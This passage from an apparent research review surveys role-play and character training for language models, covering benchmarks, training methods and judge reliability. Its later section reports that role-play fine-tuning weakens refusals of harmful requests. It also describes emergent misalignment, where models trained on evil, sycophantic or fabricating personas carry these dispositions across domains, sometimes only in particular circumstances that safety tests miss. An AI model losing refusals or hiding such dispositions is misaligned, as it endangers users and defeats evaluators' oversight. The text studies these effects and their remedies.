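| Mistral 7B, trained for role-play | 70.1 | 69.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 66.2 | 68.6 |
| Qwen 7B, trained for role-play | 60.5 | 64.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 60.5 | 67.8 |
| CharacterGLM-6B | 54.1 | 52.1 |
| Character.AI | 52.2 | 52.9 |

CharacterGLM and Character.AI did little better than chance. CharacterGLM may have done poorly partly because it was trained on Chinese dialogues, while most of the interviews were in English. Character.AI's characters gave natural answers but tended to please the user, whatever their personality. Role-play training helped Mistral a little but didn't help Qwen.

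A strong model can infer a character's disposition from their past. GPT-3.5 scored 71.3 per cent on the Big Five when its prompt contained only a written description of the character, and the same when it contained only retrieved scenes and dialogue. A developer who provides enough of Beethoven's conversations may therefore not need to describe him as difficult.

### Traits inside identity training

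In *PsyMem* (2025), Cheng, Qin and colleagues state each character's disposition explicitly by adding 26 scores to its profile: the Big Five, ten basic values such as security or achievement, six measures of social and leadership style, and five ways of handling conflict. Unlike the word "introverted", a score can express how introverted a character is. The training data come from 539 novels and include 5,414 characters. The model first learns to play characters from these profiles, then learns to use memories retrieved from a store of events and relationships.

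The tests used novels published after June 2024, so that the models were unlikely to have seen the characters in pretraining. GPT-4o scored each performance on the same psychological scales, and the researchers compared the results with the character's own scores:

$$\text{similarity}=1-\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(X_i-X_{\text{ref},i})^2}$$

The 4 is the width of the 1-to-5 scale. Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's similarity on the Big Five from 77.4 to 80.4 per cent, so its typical error fell from about 0.9 points to 0.8. Two other measures improved more. The score for using memories rose from 85.6 to 91.8, and the rate at which GPT-4o took the dialogue for human writing rose from 64.4 to 87.6.

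This measure separates models poorly, because a performance that is off by one point on every trait still scores 75. CharacterGLM-6B scored 80.7 for personality, higher than GPT-4o, although its results in *InCharacter* had been close to chance. Cheng and colleagues compared versions with and without the memory training, but not with and without the 26 scores, so it is unclear how much the scores contribute. Peng and Chen have examined whether simply adding such personality information to a prompt improves role-play.

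Training can also shift a model's traits when nobody has specified any. In *Experiences Build Characters* (Wang, Zhuang and Liu, 2026), the researchers trained Llama 3 8B further on 11 mixtures of ordinary text, including legal, medical, literary and technical writing. They used an equal amount of text from each source, about 69 million tokens, and trained by plain next-token prediction with no instructions about character. The resulting models gave different answers to a multiple-choice Big Five questionnaire. For example, training on text with more commands was associated with higher extraversion.

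The researchers call this link causal, but 11 models are too few to separate the effect of commands from the other differences between a technical manual and a novel. The questionnaire is also a self-report, with the weaknesses that *InCharacter* found. After the extra training, the model trained as a health adviser got 62.1 per cent of health questions right on MMLU, down from 69.8 per cent for the original, so part of the change in its personality scores may come from being worse at answering multiple-choice questions.

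If the effect is real, it probably occurs in identity training too. A model fine-tuned on scenes from Caesar's life written by GPT-3.5 also learns from GPT-3.5's prose, which may be why Character-LLM's Caesar recommended diplomacy and cooperation.

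## What the cases share and whether training beats a prompt

The table below puts the main systems side by side. Its last row, Open Character Training, sets dispositions instead of playing particular people.

| System | Who wrote the training words | Characters | Where the character is stored | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character-LLM | GPT-3.5 | 9 | Weights, with a full model for each | GPT-3.5's scores for interviews |
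| CharacterGLM | Crowdworkers, GPT-4, novelists, scriptwriters and users | 250 in the released part | Profile in the prompt | Human ratings and choices between replies |
| ChatHaruhi | Mostly large commercial models, working from scripts | 32 | Retrieved scenes in the prompt | Sample answers |
| RoleLLM | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 100 | Short profile in the prompt, facts in an adapter | Word overlap with reference answers, human and GPT-4 comparisons |
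| DITTO | The model being trained | 3,902 | Weights, with a name and short introduction in the prompt | GPT-4-Turbo's scores |
| Neeko | GPT-3.5 | 9 | A block of an adapter for each | GPT-3.5's scores, human ratings for one character |
| CoSER | Novelists, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet filling gaps | 17,966 | Profile and setting in the prompt | Acted scenes, scored by GPT-4o and people |
| ArcANE | GPT-5.4-mini | 87, including test characters | Stage of the character's development in the prompt | LLM judges' scores against reference answers |
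| KuaiRP | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25 | Profile in the prompt, the novel's world in the weights | Simulated conversations, checked against a list |
| Open Character Training | GLM 4.5 Air, then the model being trained | 11 dispositions | Weights | Choices between traits, a classifier |

Most of these teams described a character, had a language model write dialogue for it, trained a model on the character's side of the dialogue, and had another language model score the result. In eight of the ten systems, language models wrote most or all of the words that the trained model learned to produce.

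The systems differ most in what the user has to supply. Character-LLM, Neeko and DITTO are meant to work without a profile, so training has to provide the facts about the character. CharacterGLM, CoSER and KuaiRP still need a profile after training, just as an ordinary model does, so their training should be judged by what it adds over an ordinary model given the same profile.

### The same model before and after training

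The fairest way to measure the effect of training is to compare a model with its own untrained version. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and Kuaishou made it for KuaiRP. CharacterBench scores are out of 5 and the others are out of 100.

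| Base model | Training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | CoSER's scenes | CoSER's acting test | 41.3 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CoSER's scenes | CharacterBench | 3.64 | 3.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning and reinforcement learning | CoSER's acting test | 41.3 | 47.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning and reinforcement learning | CharacterBench | 3.64 | 3.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CoSER's scenes | CoSER's acting test | 31.7 | 47.6 |
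| Qwen3-4B | KuaiRP's full method | Consistency with varied characters | 75.3 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | KuaiRP's full method | Consistency with varied characters | 85.3 | 86.1 |

Training on CoSER's scenes greatly improved scores on a test made from similar scenes but slightly lowered them on CharacterBench. On CharacterEval, three fine-tuned models scored between 2.84 and 2.87, while the untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.09. CharacterEval is in Chinese and CoSER's scenes are in English, which may explain some of that loss but can't explain the one on CharacterBench, since Xu and colleagues used its English version.

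More specialised training doesn't necessarily carry over to other role-play tests either. *RoleCDE* (2026) describes fine-tuning two small models to make decisions that suit a role. Their scores on RoleBench, the test from RoleLLM, stayed close to what they were before fine-tuning.

Training also tends to help less as the base model improves. Wang and colleagues found that CoSER training raised the 8B model's accuracy in recognising characters' motives from 30.2 to 44.9 per cent, but the 70B model's only from 61.3 to 64.5 per cent. KuaiRP's training added 8 points to the 4B model's score for consistency with varied characters and less than 1 point to the 8B model's, and brought no stable gain on the newer Qwen3.5-9B.

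Some of what training teaches, such as reply length, is easy to put in a prompt. The untrained models in *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* wrote such long replies that their scores fell sharply, so the team added a length limit to those models' prompts. With the limit, the untrained 8B model kept its replies to a suitable length more often than the supervised version did, though reward training produced better results than either.

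### Rewarding the words that depend on the profile

The reinforcement learning in the table is a variant of GRPO, the method KuaiRP used. GRPO gives every token in a reply the same credit. Xu and colleagues noticed that their models kept producing gestures and phrases that would suit almost any character, even as the rewards rose. Their variant, role-aware policy optimisation (RAPO), gives more credit to tokens that depend on the character's profile.

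To find these tokens, the program runs the model with and without the profile and compares its uncertainty about the next token:

$$s_t=H\big(P(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)-H\big(P(\cdot\mid p,x,y_{<t})\big)$$

Here *p* is the profile, *x* is the rest of the prompt and *y*₍<ₜ₎ is the reply so far. *H* is entropy, which is higher when the model is less certain. Suppose the model splits its probability evenly among eight words without Scrooge's profile, and evenly between two words with it. Then *s*ₜ is log 8 − log 2, or about 1.39.

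A difference of at least 0.1 in either direction changes the token's weight. For the Scrooge token, the weight rises from 1 to 1.2 if the reply scored better than the others in its group and falls to 0.9 if it scored worse. This strengthens the reward for successful in-character attempts and weakens the penalty for failed ones.

RAPO scored 47.7 on the acting test, compared with 45.8 for ordinary GRPO. But Qwen2.5-7B's score for fidelity to the character, which RAPO is meant to improve, only rose from 37.4 to 37.5. The gain came from higher scores for storyline and human-like behaviour. Fine-tuning on CoSER's scenes raised fidelity to 45.2. Five doctoral students still preferred the RAPO models to the untrained ones in 70 per cent of comparisons, based on 20 scenes for each of three base models.

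### Small trained models against the models of 2026

Another option today is to prompt a much larger model. *TRACE BENCH* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 26 models on the benchmark that Kuaishou also used for KuaiRP. In it, a simulated user steers the conversation towards each item on a checklist drawn from the character's profile.

In one case the character is an accountant at the port of Barcelona, and a distant cousin asks him to release a shipment before the tax is paid. The checklist includes noticing a wrong figure, refusing without hostility and speaking at normal volume when the cousin whispers. The table gives the percentage of checklist items that some of the models satisfied.

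| Model | Type | Items satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | General | 95.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 94.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | General | 94.4 |
| Ditto-8B | Role-play | 92.9 |
| M2-her | Role-play | 87.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | General | 85.4 |
| HER-32B | Role-play | 85.2 |
| CoSER-70B | Role-play | 83.2 |
| CoSER-8B | Role-play | 53.5 |

Ten general models did better than Ditto-8B, the best role-play model. (Ditto-8B is apparently unrelated to Alibaba's DITTO, which had no model of that size.) This doesn't mean that training made the role-play models worse. Many of them are small or have old base models, and the test leaves out the untrained Llama 3.1 models that CoSER started from. A small specialised model can also come close to the leaders, as Ditto-8B did.

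The general models held up better under harder questioning too. Zhang and colleagues wrote more pointed lines of questioning for the same checklists, using the conversations in which models had failed. The ten role-play models lost 10.9 percentage points on average, and the 16 general models lost 7.0.

*MemRole* (2026) reports a similar gap on CoSER's own acting test. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.1, Gemini 3 Pro 61.9 and GPT-5.4 60.4. HER-RL, a recent role-play model trained with reinforcement learning, scored 53.1, and CoSER-70B scored 36.2.

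Xu and colleagues got nearly the opposite result on the same test. GPT-5-Chat scored 45.9 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 45.5, both below the 49.0 of the Qwen2.5-7B trained on CoSER's scenes. CoSER-8B scored 47.6, higher than CoSER-70B at 45.9. A 7B model from 2024 is unlikely to act better than GPT-5. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, which may have favoured the style of CoSER's scenes or missed the larger models' strengths.

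CoSER-70B scored 59.1, 45.9 and 36.2 on this test in three papers, so scores from different papers are not comparable. The checklist results are more convincing because they depend less on a judge's overall impression. They give someone who can afford to prompt a leading model little reason to fine-tune a small one. Training makes more sense when the model has to be small or needs knowledge of a world that its base model never learned about.

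### Do the judges agree with people?

Wang and colleagues compared several automatic scores with their human raters' preferences between models. Guessing would agree about half the time.

| Scoring method | Agreement with people, per cent |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.5 |
| BLEU (word overlap) | 75.3 |
| ROUGE-L (word overlap) | 72.0 |
| GPT-4o | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.1 |

GPT-4o, which supplied CoSER's main scores, did worse than a simple count of word sequences shared with the book. Without the original scene, it fell further, to 64.3 per cent, while DeepSeek-R1 dropped only slightly, to 77.2 per cent.

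Word overlap is still an unreliable measure of role-play quality. BLEU ranks CoSER-70B first, as the people in this test did, because that model writes most like a novel. But BLEU also scores CoSER-8B (9.4) well above GPT-4o (5.9) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (5.2), and people preferred both of those to CoSER-8B. A model could also raise its BLEU score by copying the author's phrasing, even if the result didn't convey what the character would mean.

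Using several judges can reduce bias, but not a bias they all share. *PersonaArena* (Shi, Lian and colleagues, 2026) averaged the scores of three language models. When the scores differed sharply, each model had to give evidence for its score before GPT-4o-mini made the final decision. But two of the three judges, Qwen3-32B and Mistral Small 3.2, were also among the models tested, and both finished just above GPT-4o. Qwen3-32B also played the other characters in every scene.

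Narrow questions seem to work better. In *TRACE BENCH*, seven people checked 600 checklist items, and their majority agreed with the language model judge on 558, or 93 per cent. The models being tested satisfied about 85 per cent of items on average, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed about 85 per cent of the time. 93 per cent is still good agreement, well beyond chance.

A judge also can't assess what never comes up. Zhang and colleagues examined 95 conversations that MiniMax had published from its own role-play test. After 102 messages, these had covered only 74 per cent of the points in the characters' profiles. One conversation averaged 99.5 without mentioning the character's Mafia secrets or the names of the character's demons. When the user steered the conversation, coverage of the same profiles reached 99.9 per cent within 65 messages, and the number of failures found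 rose from 24 to 185.

### Famous names and personality labels

A model that plays Harry Potter well may be following the profile it was given or recalling the books from its training. To separate the two, Peng and Chen hid the characters' names from the models, then restored them before scoring so that the judge saw the names either way. They conclude that earlier results benefited from names the models had memorised.

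The effect was small, and only GPT-4o's average fell significantly. Most of the drop came from its behaviour score, which fell from 2.84 to 2.61, while its score for accurate knowledge barely changed. Perhaps the name helps the model reproduce how the character acts, while the profile already supplies the facts.

The result would probably be different with a less detailed prompt. DITTO's models receive little more than a name, so hiding it would leave them with almost no information about the character. Famous characters are also unlike most people. Shi and colleagues built their test from 1,000 personas based on ordinary bloggers, partly because fictional characters tend to be exaggerated.

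Peng and Chen then added a personality description to the prompt, still with the name hidden. It gave the character's four-letter type from the 16 Personalities test and explained the letters. To get the type, they had the model fill in the questionnaire as the character, had Gemini interview it, or used fan votes from a website. The table shows scores out of 5 for consistency with the character.

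| Model | No personality type | Questionnaire | Interview | Fan votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.80 | 2.98 | 2.96 | 2.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.25 | 3.28 | 3.26 | 3.29 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.90 | 2.89 | 2.88 | 2.89 |

Personality information clearly improved role-play for GPT-4o, but Gemini gained very little and Llama gained nothing on this measure. Big Five scores showed a similar pattern, although Peng and Chen say that personality information consistently improves role-play.

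GPT-4o gained from its own questionnaire even though the answers came from the profile it already had, so the label added no new facts about the character. The label may have helped by stating a disposition that the model would otherwise have had to infer at every turn. A developer can get this benefit with one extra step and no training.

### Which parts of a profile matter

Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, changed one property of a profile at a time. They wrote profiles for 211 characters, 109 from well-known works and 102 invented, using the same 28 fields for each. They also rewrote every profile as continuous prose and had GPT-4o classify each character as moral or immoral.

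Five open models then played the characters in PersonaGym, an interview test scored out of 5, and in CoSER's acting test. The table gives the range of score changes across the five models.

| Change | Interviews | Acting test |
|---|---|---|
| Invented character instead of a well-known one | −0.07 to +0.01 | +1.7 to +4.5 |
| Prose instead of separate fields | −0.07 to +0.01 | −2.5 to +1.5 |
| Immoral character instead of a moral one | −0.35 to −0.20 | −9.2 to −5.9 |

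The character's fame and the profile's format made little difference, at least with full profiles of about 600 words. The result for fame is consistent with the small effect of hiding names. The result for format weakens the argument that a model needs training to read profiles in many forms.

Every model scored lower when playing immoral characters. The gap was as clear in the acting test as in the interview. One of the interview's five criteria is toxicity control, which could penalize a faithful portrayal of a villain, but the acting test has no such criterion. Rewriting a moral character as immoral lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's acting score by about 20 points, while rewriting an immoral character as moral raised it by less than 2.

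Jun and colleagues also tested a model before and after preference training. Its overall acting scores improved for both kinds of character, but the gap between them grew from 4.5 to 7.6 points. Fidelity to the character rose slightly in the moral scenes, from 15.9 to 16.7, but fell from 13.4 to 7.0 in the immoral ones. This comparison is better evidence that safety and preference training weakens the portrayal of villains than comparing different companies' models.

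To narrow the gap, Jun and colleagues change how the model chooses its words, giving more weight to the profile fields it tends to suppress. The method needs no further training and didn't make the moral characters worse.

### Using the memories in a profile

Giving a model a detailed profile doesn't guarantee that it will use the right detail at the right moment. Wang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Driven Role-Playing*, divide the task into four abilities:

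- basing the character on the profile and not on a familiar name
- picking the memory that fits the conversation
- staying within what the character knows
- turning the memory into a natural reply

One study tested 12 models on characters from 16 novels by making small changes to the same conversations. To see whether a model picks the right memory, for instance, the study replaced that memory with its opposite and checked whether the reply changed. To test the limits of the character's knowledge, it included questions about events from later in the plot.

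The models were fairly good at using their memories. In English, Qwen3-8B scored 8.0 out of 10 for picking the right memory, but only 6.6 for responding suitably to a question beyond the character's knowledge. Large general models showed the same weakness on the CHARM test.

The team then tried a more structured prompt, which divides the profile into core traits and recurring situations, gives cues that should help the model recall each one, and guides it through the four abilities in order. With this prompt, Qwen3-8B's average rose from 7.95 to 8.12, about level with the much larger GLM-4.7 (8.11) and Qwen3-Max (8.08) without it.

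That is less impressive than it sounds, because Qwen3-8B started only 0.16 points behind. If an 8B model nearly matches the largest ones, the test may be too easy to separate them. In English, the prompt raised Qwen3-8B's score on questions beyond the character's knowledge to 6.9, but its score for picking the right memory fell to 7.6. In Chinese, the memory score rose.

### Does it help to think first?

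Models often do better at mathematics when they reason step by step before answering. *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (Feng, Dou and Kong, 2025) tested whether the same is true of role-play, using 17 models and six benchmarks. Reasoning tended to lower scores on four benchmarks and raise them on two, RoleBench and InCharacter. Models trained specially for reasoning, such as OpenAI's o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also generally did poorly.

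Feng and colleagues read 50 cases from each benchmark in which reasoning had made Qwen2.5-7B perform worse, and found two main causes. The model's attention was divided between solving a problem and playing a part, and the formal style of the reasoning carried over into the character's speech. One of their examples is less clear. GPT-4-Turbo's Jack Sparrow says his stolen ship is only "temporarily misplaced", while o1-mini's says he would worry more for the thief. They prefer the first line, but Sparrow could easily have said either.

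Other results suggest that the effect of thinking depends on whose thoughts the model writes. In CoSER's test, models write private thoughts as the character, and this raised scores even without training. GPT-4o scored 60.0 with thoughts and 56.9 without, and Qwen2-72B scored 57.1 with them and 52.0 without.

Xu and colleagues later gave the model three steps to follow. It first infers what the other person wants, then how the character feels about it and how much of that feeling to show, and finally what the character would naturally try to do, even if that is unwise. Llama 3.3 70B improved by about 5 per cent on the acting test and 4 per cent on CharacterBench. Qwen2.5-14B also improved on the acting test, but its CharacterBench score fell from 3.77 to 3.68. Smaller models couldn't follow the steps reliably until they were trained with reinforcement learning.

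So the 2025 finding still holds for general reasoning and for weaker models, but reasoning from the character's point of view can help a strong model. *TRACE BENCH* can't add much here, because Zhang and colleagues turned reasoning off in every model they tested.

### Better data or a better base model?

DITTO's developers concluded that a strong base model matters more than the fine-tuning data. *CoSER* emphasizes data, arguing that role-play models lack authentic dialogue from good novels. Neither team's experiments settle the question. DITTO's largest model learned much less from dialogue generated by a weak model than from dialogue it generated itself, and CoSER's direct comparison of real and synthetic dialogue found little difference.

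The 2026 results allow a better test because they include models trained on CoSER's data but built on a different base model. Scores on CoSER's acting test seem to depend mainly on the training data. Qwen2.5-7B led Llama 3.1 8B by 9.6 points before training, but by only 1.4 points after both were trained on CoSER's scenes.

On *TRACE BENCH*, the base model matters far more. CoSER-8B and CoSER-70B were trained on the same books, but the larger model satisfied 83 per cent of the checklist items and the smaller one 53 per cent. The benchmark requires a model to follow an unfamiliar profile while a user keeps pressing it, and CoSER's data, which come from novels, contain few examples of that.

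Training data can therefore teach a model a particular kind of performance, and a model trained on scenes will do well when tested on scenes. How well it handles new profiles and awkward users depends more on the base model. The data also have to improve as the base model does, as Kuaishou found with Qwen3.5-9B.

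## Safety failures and harm to users

Developers train general assistants to refuse requests for dangerous help. Fine-tuning such an assistant to play a character often makes it refuse less reliably, even when the new training data contain nothing dangerous.

A refusal usually begins in the first few words of a reply, with an apology or a statement that the assistant can't help. Role-play training makes other openings more likely, such as a pirate's "Aye" or a killer's taunt. Once a reply begins in such a character's voice, the model tends to continue as the character would, and these characters seldom refuse a request because it is unsafe. The training loss only measures how well the model predicts the training examples, so it doesn't preserve the model's earlier tendency to refuse.

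### Refusals before and after role-play training

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, trained a separate copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct on each of the 95 English-speaking characters in RoleBench, the RoleLLM dataset. They gave every copy a standard set of harmful requests, and GPT-4o judged which replies were refusals. The original model refused 98.5 per cent of the requests, and the trained copies refused 74.8 per cent on average. Role-play scores rose from 19.6 to 27.3 after training.

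The loss of safety varied greatly between characters. The model playing the killer Freddy Krueger refused 23.5 per cent of the requests, and the one playing Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7 per cent. Stephen Hawking refused 88.9 per cent and Queen Catherine 94.0 per cent. Amiable characters can also make a model less safe. The paper's title refers to Po, the hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, whose playful manner the model used to justify a harmful action.

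Some of the average loss may have little to do with character. RoleBench contains no refusals, so all 95 models were trained only on compliant answers, and earlier research found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. Zhao and colleagues didn't train a copy on the same requests with plain answers, which would have separated the effect of character from that of fine-tuning. The differences between characters are better evidence that character matters, because the characters answered many of the same requests.

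A refusal rate also doesn't show how much harm a model could do. Gaston might boast about a crime without giving any useful help.

### Keeping the model close to its original answers

The proposed remedy, Safety-Aware Role-Play Fine-Tuning (SaRFT), first looks for training examples likely to weaken safety. For a request *x* and an answer *y*, it compares three probabilities from the original model: *P*₀ with no special prompt, *P*_role with the character's profile, and *P*_unsafe with the profile and an instruction to behave unsafely. The two scores are

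$$s_{\text{role}}=\log\frac{P_{\text{role}}(y\mid x)}{P_0(y\mid x)},\qquad s_{\text{unsafe}}=\log\frac{P_{\text{unsafe}}(y\mid x)}{P_0(y\mid x)}$$

SaRFT flags an example if *s*_unsafe is higher than *s*_role. *P*₀ appears in both scores and cancels out, so the test is whether the unsafe instruction makes the answer more probable than the role instruction does. A flagged answer needn't be dangerous, and Gaston's were often just ruder and more exaggerated than his others. SaRFT flagged 41 per cent of his examples and 20 per cent of Hawking's.

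The model still trains on every example, but the flagged ones add a second term to the loss:

$$L=L_{\text{supervised}}+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\Vert\,P_0)$$

*P* gives the model's current probabilities, and λ sets how strongly training penalizes changes from the original ones. The table shows averages for ten characters. The refusal rates cover three sets of harmful requests.

| Model | Measure | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | SaRFT |
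|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Refusals, per cent | 95.1 | 73.0 | 87.1 |
| | Role-play score | 21.5 | 26.6 | 26.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Refusals, per cent | 94.3 | 81.3 | 92.0 |
| | Role-play score | 18.8 | 26.4 | 26.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Refusals, per cent | 98.1 | 91.4 | 95.2 |
| | Role-play score | 19.9 | 28.6 | 28.7 |

SaRFT recovered more than half of the lost refusals on every model, with almost no loss in role-play performance. Most of the improvement on Llama did not depend on how the examples were selected. When Zhao and colleagues applied the second term to randomly chosen examples, Llama refused 82.9 per cent of requests, a gain about 70 per cent as large as the full method's. SaRFT recovered only about half of Llama's lost resistance to deliberate attacks. The researchers tested no model larger than 9B parameters.

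### Character as a hidden variable

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The usual explanation is that the model generalises from the wrong or unsafe content. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that the model can also learn a disposition that affects its answers on every subject. They call this disposition "character" and treat it as a hidden variable, which can be inferred only from its effects.

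Su and colleagues took 6,000 user questions in each of three domains: health, careers and car maintenance. They had GPT-5 answer them in a fixed persona, as an evil assistant, a sycophantic one or one that confidently makes things up. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on the answers from one domain at a time and tested the resulting models on other subjects. For comparison, they also trained models on answers that were merely incorrect.

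Models trained on the evil persona showed clear malicious intent far more often than those trained on incorrect advice, which scored close to zero. All three personas carried over to domains outside the training data, sycophancy and fabrication more strongly than malice. Training on the evil persona hardly changed scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, so these models had kept their knowledge but used it differently. Training on incorrect advice lowered the scores.

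In line with this explanation, training examples that moved the models' activations further along the persona vector for evil led to more evil behaviour. Su and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't establish the cause. They also found that a model can behave normally in ordinary conversation and show the learned disposition only in particular circumstances, so a standard safety test may miss it.

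The comparison with incorrect advice is imperfect because the datasets differ in how obvious the harm is, as well as in whether there is a persona. An evil assistant's answers are openly malicious, whereas bad advice can look like an honest mistake.

An evil assistant differs somewhat from a fictional villain because it answers real people's questions, and nothing indicates to the model that it is playing a role. Character-LLM trained its Voldemort on scenes with a setting and other characters, which might help the model confine his malice to the story. RoleBench's characters are closer to the evil assistant because they answer ordinary requests. Neither study compared the two kinds of training data.

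### Why villains come out too mild

Writers and game developers have the opposite complaint, that safety training leaves models unable to play a convincing villain. Yi and colleagues found in their tests that models portray characters less faithfully as the characters become less moral. Deductions averaged 3.41 points for negative traits, 3.23 for neutral ones and 3.16 for positive ones. Among villains, the largest deductions were for hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness, at 3.52 to 3.55 points.

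The models often replaced cunning with anger. In one scene, the fairy queen Maeve tries to talk her way into the tower of a suspicious king, Erawan. Claude Opus 4.1 had her insult him openly and had him threaten her in return. GLM-4.6 wrote a wary battle of wits, which was closer to both characters. GLM-4.6 ranked first of 18 models at playing villains but tenth for general conversation. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked 14th at villains and tied for first in conversation.

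Yi and colleagues conclude that models struggle with the traits that safety training discourages. Their figures don't fit this perfectly, because moral paragons described as loyal lost 3.43 points, about the same as manipulative egoists, and safety training doesn't obviously discourage loyalty. Jun and colleagues provide stronger evidence for the conclusion by testing one model before and after preference training.

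### Whether fidelity and safety have to conflict

Most of what a villain does harms only other characters. Maeve can lie to Erawan without deceiving the reader, and a faithful portrayal requires the lie. Instructions for a real crime would also work outside the story, but a faithful portrayal seldom requires them, just as a novel about a poisoner doesn't need a usable recipe. A villain can also refuse in character, as HyCoRA's Freddy Krueger did when he scornfully declined to write a program.

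SaRFT's results suggest that much of the conflict between safety and role-play comes from current training methods, since the models regained most of their refusals and played their characters about as well. But the role-play score measures overlap in wording, which is a poor test of whether a model plays a villain convincingly. Yi and colleagues suggest that GLM-4.6 may separate fiction from harm, but they didn't test whether it was as safe as the models it beat.

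Staying faithful to a character still conflicts with user safety when the character's victim is the user. Suppose a companion app offers a possessive lover who resents the user's friends and sulks when the user wants to leave. Even if every line suits the character, the user is still being manipulated. Better training can't make this character both faithful and harmless, so the developer has to soften it or decide who may talk to it.

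### Emotional dependence

Users' reactions to a 2023 change in Replika, a companion app, showed how attached people can become to a character. In February its developer, Luka, blocked erotic role-play with the app's characters. Many users said their companion had turned cold or become a different person, and moderators of a user forum posted links to suicide prevention services. Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, replied that the company had never intended the app for erotic use. In March Luka restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before the change.

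A four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, reported in 2025, gives more systematic evidence. Among 981 participants, those who used ChatGPT more each day tended to report more loneliness, more emotional dependence and less contact with other people. The researchers randomly assigned people to different kinds of conversation but not to different amounts of use, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than the reverse. ChatGPT is a general assistant, and a character built for companionship could have stronger effects.

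Companies have a financial reason not to examine user dependence too closely, because dependent and satisfied users produce similar engagement figures, which Meta and MiniMax use to improve their models.

### Minors

The best-known case involving a character is that of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, especially one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Zhao and colleagues cite his death as a reason for their research but note that no definitive evidence links it to the chatbot.

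His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Character.AI expressed its condolences and added messages directing users to a crisis line. In court it argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech, but in May 2025 the judge declined to accept this so early in the case. In November 2025 the company barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

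Two other controversies helped bring about new laws. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after many conversations with ChatGPT about suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility in court, saying that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had repeatedly urged him to seek help. The press also obtained internal Meta documents that year. According to Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*, they reportedly showed Meta's chatbot having "romantic" and "sensual" chats with children. Meta said the examples were mistakes and that it had removed them.

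### Real people and borrowed characters

In October 2024 Drew Crecente found a Character.AI chatbot that used the name and school photograph of his daughter Jennifer, whose former boyfriend had murdered her in 2006. An unknown user had created the chatbot, and its profile described her as a video game journalist, which is her uncle's profession. Character.AI deleted it and said it had broken the company's rules against impersonation.

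Deleting a character after a complaint does little to help people who never learn that it exists. The law may not help a family like the Crecentes either. California, for example, protects a dead person's name and likeness only if the person's identity had commercial value when they died or gained it because of their death.

Role-play models can also get facts wrong. Character-LLM's Martin Luther King, speaking in the first person, gives the wrong year for the March on Washington. A model of a living person could make equally confident mistakes about that person's opinions or private life.

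In 2025, Disney demanded that Character.AI stop using its characters, citing copyright infringement and chatbots that could harm children. Character.AI removed the characters and said that rights holders should decide how people interact with their creations and that it wanted to work with them. Disney bid for Character.AI's assets a year later, which suggests that the studio did not object to talking characters as such.

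Research systems raise the same issue on a smaller scale. CoSER's source books include *A Game of Thrones*, which is still in copyright. In a 2025 case against Anthropic, a US federal judge ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. That ruling was about training, but a model that plays a protected character also reproduces the character in its output, which is closer to what Disney complained about.

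### California's companion chatbot laws

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. This probably includes some general assistants as well as role-play services. The law exempts a video game character only if it can't talk about anything except the game.

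If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must say clearly that it is artificial. The operator must also have a procedure for conversations about suicide. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

On 10 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second law, SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. OpenAI supported it (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, 2026). The table compares the two laws' rules for minors, using the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

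| | SB 243 | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the protections | Users the operator knows are minors | All users, unless the operator determines their age |
| Time limits | A reminder to take a break every three hours | One hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the limits |
| Sex and romance | Measures against sexually explicit images and encouragement | Also measures against expressing or simulating romantic interest |
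| Memory of earlier conversations | No rule | Off by default, with some exceptions |
| Emotional reliance | No rule | Measures against encouraging it, and against excessive flattery |
| Checks on the operator | No audit | A risk assessment before release, and independent audits |

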